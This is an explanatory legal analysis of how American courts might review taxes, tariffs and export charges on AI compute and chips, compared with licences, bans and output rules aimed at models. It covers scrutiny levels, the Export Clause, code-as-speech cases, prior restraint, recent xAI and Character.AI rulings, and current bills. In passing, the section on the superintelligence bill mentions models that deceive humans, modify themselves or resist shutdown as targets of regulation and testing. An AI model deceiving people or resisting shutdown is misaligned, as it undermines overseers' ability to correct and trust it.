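# How courts and oversight bodies review taxes, fees and tariffs on AI computing and chips

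## The measures in question and how closely courts look at them

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on large numbers of specialised chips. A government that wants fewer or safer models can raise the price of these chips and the processing power they supply, known as compute. It can also regulate the models themselves by setting rules on who may build them, when a company may release them and what they may produce. Raising the price may meet less resistance in court, because American courts seldom strike down a tax for being unwise but look closely at laws that restrict speech, and language models produce mostly text. However, American law also contains limits that apply only to charges. Under one of them, the government may not tax a sale abroad even if it may ban that sale.

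### Prices and restrictions

A compute levy is any compulsory charge on buying, owning, renting or using compute. A legislature can impose it on the hardware, on the hours a customer rents the hardware, or on tokens, the small units of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads and produces and that companies use to bill customers. The choice determines who pays. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of options from a Vanderbilt University policy centre, lists data centre operators as the payers of a computer equipment tax, and AI companies and their business customers as the payers of a token tax. Representative Greg Casar has introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress to tax token usage, H.R. 10044. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of data centre services, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

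In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff, or import charge, on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*). He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security. Chips for data centres in the United States are exempt, so the tariff does little to make computing more expensive for American AI companies. A review due on 1 July could end this exemption, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

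An export charge is any payment a seller must make to the state to send goods abroad, whatever it is called. In August 2025, for example, Nvidia and AMD said they would pay the US government 15% of their chip sales in China (Buchwald and Eadicicco). With a regulated chip price, the state fixes or caps what the seller may charge but takes no money itself. Current federal bills propose something close to this for electricity rather than chips. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one of them, the No Harm Data Centers Act, which would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need.

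Direct model restrictions are rules aimed at the model itself, and the mildest is a disclosure duty. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, would require developers to report AI incidents, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of the bill's sponsors is widening that duty. A licence requirement keeps a model off the market until an official approves it. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a moratorium on data centres until Congress had, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* by Heffernan, a commentator hostile to the bill. A release ban, such as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has no approval process. An output rule limits what a model may produce, or for whom. Texas requires websites to check a visitor's age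 before showing sexual material, and a legislature could write the same rule for chatbots.

### The three levels of review

When someone claims that a law violates a constitutional right, an American judge first chooses how strictly to test the law. That choice determines how good a reason the government needs and who has to supply it. For AI, the right most often at stake is the First Amendment right to free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court described all three levels of strictness in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the case on the Texas law.

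Rational-basis review is the lightest standard, and every law must pass it. A law stands if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could give it a rational basis. The legislature does not have to produce evidence. In practice, the challenger has to refute every plausible reason for the law, including reasons that no legislator gave.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden protected speech only incidentally or without regard to its content. The government must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), the harm must be real rather than conjectural, and a preventive rule must contribute materially to solving a serious problem. This is a problem for AI safety law, much of which aims to prevent disasters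 that have not happened.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech because of what it communicates. The government must prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive means would serve it. The U.S. Supreme Court has described the test as almost always "fatal in fact" and said that it had upheld a law under the test in only one speech case. That case concerned a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations, and the Court deferred to the executive on national security. A government defending a ban on AI models on security grounds would cite the case, though the Court called that use of the test unusual.

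A hypothetical rule shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer the public any model above a certain size until they have tested it for 90 days. The state can cite expert warnings and a handful of incidents, but it has no measurement of how many dangers the testing would catch.

- On rational-basis review the rule stands, because a legislator could reasonably believe that testing finds faults.
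- On intermediate scrutiny the result turns on the evidence. The state has to persuade the judge that the danger is real, that 90 days of testing helps, and that the rule does not hold back far more speech than it needs to.
- On strict scrutiny the companies can point to something milder, say a 30-day delay or tests confined to dangerous functions, and the state must prove that the milder rule would fail. With that evidence it probably cannot.

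Three courts reviewed the Texas law, each under a different level of scrutiny. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The court of appeals applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The U.S. Supreme Court held that both courts had used the wrong level, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law by six votes to three. The level of scrutiny did not fully determine the outcome, since the law survived under two of the three, but only the court that applied the strictest test ruled against Texas.

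The decision is also relevant to prices. The Court set aside its earlier strict-scrutiny cases on sexual material because they concerned outright bans, whereas Texas had only put a condition on access. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that criticises the ruling, reads it as holding that burdens and bans can fall under different levels of review. If that became a general principle, it would help in defending the compute levy, which forbids nothing. But the reasoning may not apply more widely, because the Court relied on the state's power to keep certain material from children even though adults have a right to it, and little other speech can be restricted for children but not for adults.

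### Three questions about any charge

The level of review matters only when a charge burdens a right. Before that, a court may ask whether whoever imposed the charge had the power to do so. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, as quoted in Rieders Travis' *Tariffs*, that this includes the power to impose tariffs. A president therefore needs a statute to impose them. In that case, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise the President's tariffs. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), these ranged from a 10% baseline on all trading partners to as much as 145% on some Chinese goods. The Court did not consider whether the tariffs were good policy. Any charge that a president announces on his own raises the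 same question of authority. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that in November 2026 Trump promised "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, and said that he had not yet told his own officials. Unless Congress enacts that tax, a court would ask which existing statute allows it.

A constitutional rule may also forbid the charge outright. The most important such rule for chips is the Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A judge applying the clause does not weigh the government's reasons against the burden, as under the levels of review. Congress also cannot cure a violation by passing a statute, a point that the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) makes about the China sales. Because the clause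 covers only taxes and duties, the government can block a chip's export without violating it, but may violate it by charging for the export. The clause does not bar a general tax that applies to all property alike, rather than to goods because they are being exported, so it would not normally bar an ordinary compute levy.

The three levels of scrutiny matter only for the remaining question, whether the charge burdens a protected right. Buying chips or renting computer time looks like commercial conduct rather than speech. For laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, the Congressional Research Service (2025) finds that the Supreme Court has been inconsistent, sometimes applying intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational-basis review. Review of a compute levy probably starts near the bottom of that range. It could become stricter because, according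 to the Congressional Research Service's overview, courts have also applied free-speech scrutiny to some laws that regulate non-expressive activity but fall disproportionately on people engaged in speech. Much of the dispute is over whether a levy on a few AI companies is such a law.

### Taxes, fees, tariffs, penalties and conditions

Which of these questions matters most depends on how the court classifies the charge. Types of charge differ in what event makes the money due and in what the payer receives.

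| Charge | What makes it due | What the payer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Owning, buying, selling or earning something | Nothing in particular; the money supports the state in general |
| User fee | Using a government service | The service, at a price that roughly matches the use |
| Tariff | Bringing goods into the country | Entry for the goods |
| Penalty | Breaking a rule | Nothing; the aim is to stop the conduct |
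| Licence condition | Seeking a permission | The permission |

Judges look at how a charge operates, whatever the statute calls it. The Supreme Court once struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany a cargo, as applied to exports. Every export shipment needed one, so the tax was in effect a tax on exporting. A genuine user fee can survive the Export Clause, but the Congressional Research Service observes that courts are less likely to accept that label when the amount depends on the quantity or value of the goods, since a cargo worth twice as much does not necessarily take twice the work to inspect.

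Taxes and penalties can also be hard to tell apart. Texas may collect up to $10,000 for each day a website omits the age check, which is clearly a penalty. But a levy on training high enough to stop all training would have much the same effect as a fine. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow AI down. A legislature that defends a compute levy in court as a source of revenue therefore has a harder time claiming that the levy makes AI safer. If it stresses the deterrent effect instead, it invites comparison with a penalty.

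Under the H200 arrangement, the United States licenses certain AI chips for sale to China and collects 25%. The chips come from Taiwan, and The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* explains that those bound for China must pass through the United States for testing and are charged the tariff on entry. The charge is an import tariff by name and timing, but a critic could equally call it the price of an export licence, or an export tax collected a few days before the chips leave. Each description falls under a different rule. Section 232 governs the tariff, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) bars fees in connection with licence applications, and the Export Clause bars export taxes altogether.

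### The positions in dispute

Defenders of a compute levy see it as an ordinary tax on a business input, which a legislature may impose for any rational purpose. Opponents argue that people need compute to build and use models that produce speech, so a levy on it, especially one confined to a few companies, can burden speech and should face a stricter test. Supporters of the charges on chip sales to China argue that the United States may charge for access to the Chinese market because it controls the licences and Section 232 lets it collect the money as a tariff. Critics argue that these charges are unlawful because a charge on goods that enter the country only to leave again does not adjust imports, and amounts to either a licence fee, which ECRA prohibits, or an export tax, which the Constitution prohibits.

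## How courts review direct restrictions on AI models

A compute levy is safer in court than a direct restriction on models only if the restriction would face a stricter test. No American law yet requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model, so no court has reviewed such a requirement. Judges would have to reason from decisions from around 2000 about encryption and copying software, and from a few recent rulings on AI, most of them issued early in their cases.

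### Computer code as speech

In the 1990s, people needed a US export licence to send strong encryption software abroad or post it on the internet. By the end of the decade, these licences came from the Commerce Department bureau now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports today. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held 2–1 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that cryptographers exchange ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something. The ruling is not a precedent,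 because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened the rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share information and ideas. The court added that because code also performs functions, a rule aimed at those functions should face intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules Junger challenged, which had changed by then, would pass that test.

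The Second Circuit did decide that question for a different program in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The judges agreed with Corley that DeCSS was speech, but they applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that stopped him from posting the program or knowingly linking to copies of it. They observed that a program can take effect at the click of a mouse, while a recipe has no effect until a person reads it and decides to follow it.

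The intermediate test in these cases comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The test applies when one act combines expression with conduct and the government regulates the conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. The copyright law met this condition because Congress was concerned about unlocked films, not about what a programmer might learn from reading DeCSS.

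The same reasoning would help a government that restricts models able to break into computer networks, since the harm comes from what the software does. It fits less well when the danger is that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, because the harm then depends on a person acting on the answer, as with the recipe. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case on material support for terrorist organisations, the Supreme Court refused to use the *O'Brien* test because the plaintiffs would have broken the law by giving advice. A company could argue that a rule against dangerous answers likewise depends on what the model communicates, and should face stricter review than intermediate scrutiny.

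### Prior restraint

A prior restraint blocks speech in advance rather than punishing it afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even when the government cites national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a trial judge did block *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. That case is probably the closest analogy to restricting a model that can help build weapons, but the government abandoned it after a newspaper published similar information, and no appeals court ruled on the order.

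A release licence invites the same objection because the developer cannot publish until an official agrees. The official may use the power to favour some speakers, and a long delay can do as much damage as a refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court therefore required censors to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, a censor had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it, and the court had to rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules lacked such safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on broad national-security grounds, and an application that reached the President had no deadline.

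Permits can need fewer procedural safeguards when officials don't consider the speaker's message. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards for Chicago's permits for large park events, because officials looked at matters such as crowd size and damage. The city still needed clear standards and a route to court. A government that licensed models based on hacking tests would argue that it, too, was not judging what the models say. That argument would be weaker if examiners withheld a licence because of the content of a model's sample answers.

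The objection also assumes that releasing a model is speech. Regulators approve drugs and aircraft before sale without any First Amendment problem, and a court that saw a model as only a product would treat a licence requirement for it the same way.

### Recent rulings on AI

The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, much as an editor does. Without finally deciding whether either law was valid, the Court set aside both appeals court judgments and sent the cases back for a fuller study of what the laws covered. It also left open the status of feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without applying content standards.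 Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether the Constitution would still protect a company's choices if the company left an AI tool to decide for itself which posts were hateful. *Moody* therefore helps a developer defend rules that its staff wrote for a chatbot, but it helps much less with the chatbot's other output.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Middle District of Florida, May 2025), a trial judge considered whether chatbot output is speech. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. But she let the company rely on its users'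 right to receive speech. Other judges do not have to follow her reasoning, and no appeals court will review it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Judges have had less difficulty where a person uses AI to make a political point. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged AB 2839, a California law against deceptive election content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny and blocked most of the law in October 2024, then struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law, which required large platforms to remove or label such videos, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Kohls was plainly the speaker even though he used AI, so the case offers little guidance on text that a model writes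 on its own.

The most advanced challenge to a law on AI developers is the suit against California's AB 2013 by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. The law requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI claims that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

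Courts apply one of three tests to a law that makes a company publish something. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe how the choice of test has become less predictable. Strict scrutiny is the default. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts may use the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The mildest test, from *Zauderer*, allows the state to require factual and uncontroversial statements that reasonably relate to its aim and do not unduly burden the company. Most laws reviewed under *Zauderer* survive, but since 2018 courts have interpreted "controversial" more broadly, and some judges would limit the test to misleading advertising.

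On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers compare models. He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the law does not aim to correct deception, and said it was too early to tell whether California had asked for more than it needed. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he also saw a distinct possibility of xAI eventually winning. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has asked the Ninth Circuit to apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate product information reach the public (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*). According to Atkins (2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the hearing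 on 18 November and referred to recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

xAI made a much broader claim in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 required developers of systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In its suit of April 2026 the company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). Complying, it said, would mean retraining or constraining Grok to match the state's views on fairness (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). For support it cited *Moody* and *303 Creative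 v. Elenis*, the 2023 decision that a state could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples (Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). If a court accepted this theory, almost any rule about how to train a model would become a speech case. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, but it argued that the law violated equal protection and did not adopt the free-speech claim.

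The Colorado court has not ruled on any of this. In late April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides and the Justice Department, who expected the legislature to change the law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools influence important decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). The new law drops many of the provisions that xAI attacked, which could leave the court with little to decide (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The suit remains open, and LawFuel reports that the suspension also covers the new law, until 14 days after the court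 rules on a motion xAI has not yet filed.

Minnesota has gone further and banned a capability. Its law, in force since 1 August 2026, forbids AI tools that turn a real person's picture into a sexual image, with penalties of up to $500,000 (CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). xAI called the law an overbroad restriction on the content of speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling therefore gives other states no precedent for banning a model's abilities. xAI appealed the same day.

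The First Amendment also stops officials from punishing a developer for its own public statements. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, finding that the company was likely to prove retaliation for taking the dispute public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it heard a separate case. Because a retaliation claim depends on the official's motive, a developer can bring one over a refused licence without first persuading the judge that its model's output is speech.

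### The dispute over outputs and weights

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally protects what a model writes. They accept that the model itself has no rights and rely instead on the rights of companies, users and readers. A company chooses what its model will say, so some of the output reflects the company's views. People also use models to write their own speech. Their strongest argument is based on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without asking whether the foreign senders had any First Amendment rights. If readers have that right even when the sender has none, a government that bans a chatbot's answers on some subject has to justify restricting what people can read.

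Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a person writes a book or designs a video game, the audience receives something the author meant to communicate. The developers of a large language model, by contrast, build a system that can produce almost any sentence, and they neither know nor endorse most of what it writes. The user who asks a question is not the speaker of the answer either. Salib also warns that if strict scrutiny protected every output, governments could do little about a model that taught people to make weapons until it was too late.

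Salib's argument is strongest when a general-purpose model gives an unexpected answer, and weakest when the company has deliberately shaped the answer. A developer that writes detailed instructions on how its chatbot should discuss abortion has made an editorial choice much like those in *Moody*. The argument that readers have a right to receive speech is harder for Salib to avoid, because it does not depend on anyone's intention, and even the judge in *Garcia* let the company raise it. But the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors, and no appeals court has yet extended this right to text without a human author.

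A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that it learns in training and uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Supporters of open release compare weights to the code in *Bernstein* and *Corley*. Alan Rozenshtein, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), replies that courts protected source code because programmers read it and learn from it, while nobody reads weights to find out what their maker thinks. This distinction is persuasive for most purposes, though researchers do study weights and publish findings about them. Even if a court protected weights as speech, a ban on releasing dangerous ones would probably face intermediate scrutiny, as the ban on DeCSS did, because the government would be concerned with what the files can do.

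### Bills and state laws

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who tried to develop or deploy such a system could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment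 (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The approval requirement is the part most open to a prior-restraint claim. The outcome would depend heavily on details the new department would have to settle, such as the deadline for a decision and the grounds for refusal. If approval turned on tests of whether a model resists shutdown or breaks into networks, the government could compare the requirement to the park permit. The President's executive order of June 2026 avoids the objection because it only sets up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

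The bans would need separate analysis. Roll Call reports that the bill also prohibits systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to modify their own functions, to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Self-modification is something software does, so a ban on it fits *Corley* fairly well. Deception happens through what a model tells people, so a company would argue that banning it targets content. The government would have a compelling interest in preventing a catastrophe, but under strict scrutiny it would also have to prove that a milder measure, such as blocking the dangerous answers, would not work. Companies could also challenge the definition of superintelligence as too vague, because a criminal law must be clear about what it forbids. They could argue that "a broad range of domains or tasks" already describes models on the market.

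Senators have discussed a narrower power that would let the government block a particular release, subject to court review. This would answer part of the *Freedman* objection, but much depends on who has to start the case. If the release can go ahead unless the government persuades a judge within days, the process resembles what the Supreme Court required of film censors. If the block stays in place until the developer sues and wins, the developer bears the delay and the burden of proof, and the presumption against prior restraints remains a serious obstacle. In either case, an emergency power to stop one model on specific evidence would be easier to defend than a rule that holds back every advanced model until an agency approves it.

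State laws already impose duties on AI developers based on the amount of compute used to train their models. California's SB 53 applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and disclose how they assess and reduce serious risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. A federal bill, S. 2938, also uses 10^26 operations to define an advanced system, according to an unofficial summary by Congress Docket. None of these thresholds depends on the content of a model's output, so the thresholds alone give a court little reason to apply strict scrutiny.

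The disclosure duty in SB 53 is easier to attack. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online companies report on the risks their products posed to children. The judges objected that companies had to give opinions on what was harmful. A developer could object to publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk on the same ground, since it calls for more judgement than a list of training data. California would answer that SB 53 lets each developer describe its own methods without adopting the state's view. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013 should indicate which disclosures about AI products count as commercial speech, and so may show how strong that answer is. A tax on the same 10^26 operations would require no published statement, so a developer would have to base its free-speech argument on something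 else, most likely the old press-tax cases.

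## The case for treating a compute levy as an ordinary tax

The Constitution lets Congress "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises", and since the 1930s the Supreme Court has rarely found that a federal tax exceeded this power. An excise is a tax on an activity or a transaction, such as the federal taxes on fuel and cigarettes. Supporters of a compute levy argue that it is an excise if Congress passes it, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects it, and companies owe it for selling or using compute. Congress could then set the rate and decide who pays for any rational reason. A developer challenging the levy would have few arguments besides free speech. For that argument, it could cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Court struck down a tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

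### The bills before Congress

Representative Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, would make a company calculate two amounts and pay the larger. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of the company's tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. A company with tokens worth $12 billion and AI revenue of $10 billion would owe $300 million, since the token calculation gives $240 million and the revenue calculation gives $300 million. One of the bill's backers said in a TaxProf Blog interview that the revenue calculation would stop companies from avoiding the tax by changing what counts as a token.

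These rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and increase when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with the Labor Department's U-4 rate, which also counts people who have given up looking for work. PRIA's legislation-tracker summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, says the tax would cover firms that develop, modify or sell access to large general-purpose models. The tax would exclude some research and nonprofit uses and begin one year after enactment. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), if anyone can download a model's weights, the tax would fall on the company that deploys the model, and only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs.

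Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, it contains a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a 50% tax on excess profits and a tax on AI usage. The taxes would fall on the largest technology companies and pay for worker programmes, and the bill had no co-sponsors when Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) described it. Only the usage tax is a compute levy. It taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, according to the tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026).

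Senator Wyden's discussion draft of November 2026 would place an excise tax on the gross receipts of data centre services, at a rate he has yet to set. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* quotes a "low single-digit rate". Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) says data centres used by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would pay more. The draft would also withdraw four tax breaks from data centres. Its 25-megawatt size threshold applies to the rule on one of these breaks, for privately owned property funds, and not to the excise tax. Wyden will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from January, and Akin notes that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, released the draft with him.

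Other proposals tax data centres in simpler ways. Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested a tax of 10% on their gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity at data centres with a capacity above one megawatt. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

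The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House, as Casar's and Salinas's did. The Senate may amend a House tax bill, so Congress could still adopt Kelly's or Wyden's tax as an amendment. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Taxes that aim to change behaviour

AI companies could argue that these taxes are really attempts to hold back AI. Some supporters partly agree. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that Congress should tax AI "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". Ramzanali lists discouraging layoffs and checking the power of large companies among the purposes a tax can serve.

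The Supreme Court has rejected arguments of this kind for more than a century. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), it let Congress tax margarine coloured to look like butter at forty times the rate for plain margarine. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), a dealer had not paid a yearly $200 tax on dealers in machine guns and certain other weapons. He argued that Congress wanted to suppress the trade and had no interest in the money. The Court answered that every tax discourages the taxed activity to some extent, and that judges should not search for hidden motives behind a measure that raises revenue. The tax had raised very little, with only 27 dealers paying it in 1934 and 22 in 1935.

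The Court went a little further in *United States v. Kahriger* (1953), holding that a tax can be valid even if it deters the taxed activity and raises a negligible sum. The case concerned a yearly tax of $50 that Congress had imposed on people who took bets for a living, at a time when most states banned gambling. In 1968 the Court ruled that gamblers could refuse to register for the tax because registering would incriminate them, but it did not overturn its holding on Congress's taxing power.

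A steep compute levy cannot both raise large sums and sharply slow training, but this matters little in court because the government needs to show only that the levy raises some money. The government can admit that Congress also hoped to slow AI down.

### When a tax becomes a penalty

A charge can still be so punitive that it stops being a tax. The leading example is a federal charge on child labour. In 1918 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban goods made with child labour from interstate trade. Congress responded with a 10% tax on the yearly net profits of businesses that employed children below certain ages. Drexel Furniture, a North Carolina company, paid $6,312.79 because a boy under 14 had worked in its factory, then sued for a refund.

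In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922) the Court called the charge a penalty and struck it down. A factory owed the full 10% whether it employed one child for a day or hundreds all year. An employer who did not know a worker was under age owed nothing, and judges associate a knowledge requirement with punishment. Labor Department inspectors helped enforce the charge, although collecting taxes was not their job.

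Chief Justice Roberts considered the same features in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) and reached the opposite result. The Affordable Care Act required most people without health insurance to make a payment, which the statute called a penalty. The Court upheld it as a tax by five votes to four. Roberts noted that the payment was far below the price of insurance for most people and could never exceed it. It did not depend on anyone's state of mind, and the IRS collected it in the usual way, without criminal prosecutions. People who went uninsured and made the payment broke no law. The government expected it to raise about $4 billion a year. Because the payment qualified as a tax even under the strict approach of *Drexel*, Roberts did not decide when a charge becomes too punitive to be a tax.

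To see how this test might apply to AI, suppose Congress charges a fixed amount per 10^20 operations. A developer spends $100 million on computing to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The run contains a million taxable units (10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6), so the developer owes $1 million at $1 per unit, or $1 billion at $1,000 per unit. For comparison, if the run used 100 million kilowatt-hours, a plausible figure for recent chips, Salinas's electricity tax would come to $1 million.

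| | Child labour charge (struck down, 1922) | Health insurance payment (upheld, 2012) | Levy at $1 per unit | Levy at $1,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10% of a year's profits, even for one child on one day | Never more than the price of insurance | 1% of the cost of the computing | Ten times the cost of the computing |
| Depends on knowledge or intent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who enforces it | Tax collectors and the Labor Department | The IRS | The IRS | The IRS |

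The levy is plainly a tax at $1, but this is less certain at $1,000, even though only the amount differs. Developers would argue that hardly anyone can pay ten times the cost of the computing, so the levy is effectively a ban and does not leave the real choice that Roberts described. The government would reply that the levy rises in proportion to use, as a fuel tax does. Halving the size of a run would halve the levy, whereas Drexel owed the full charge as soon as it employed one boy.

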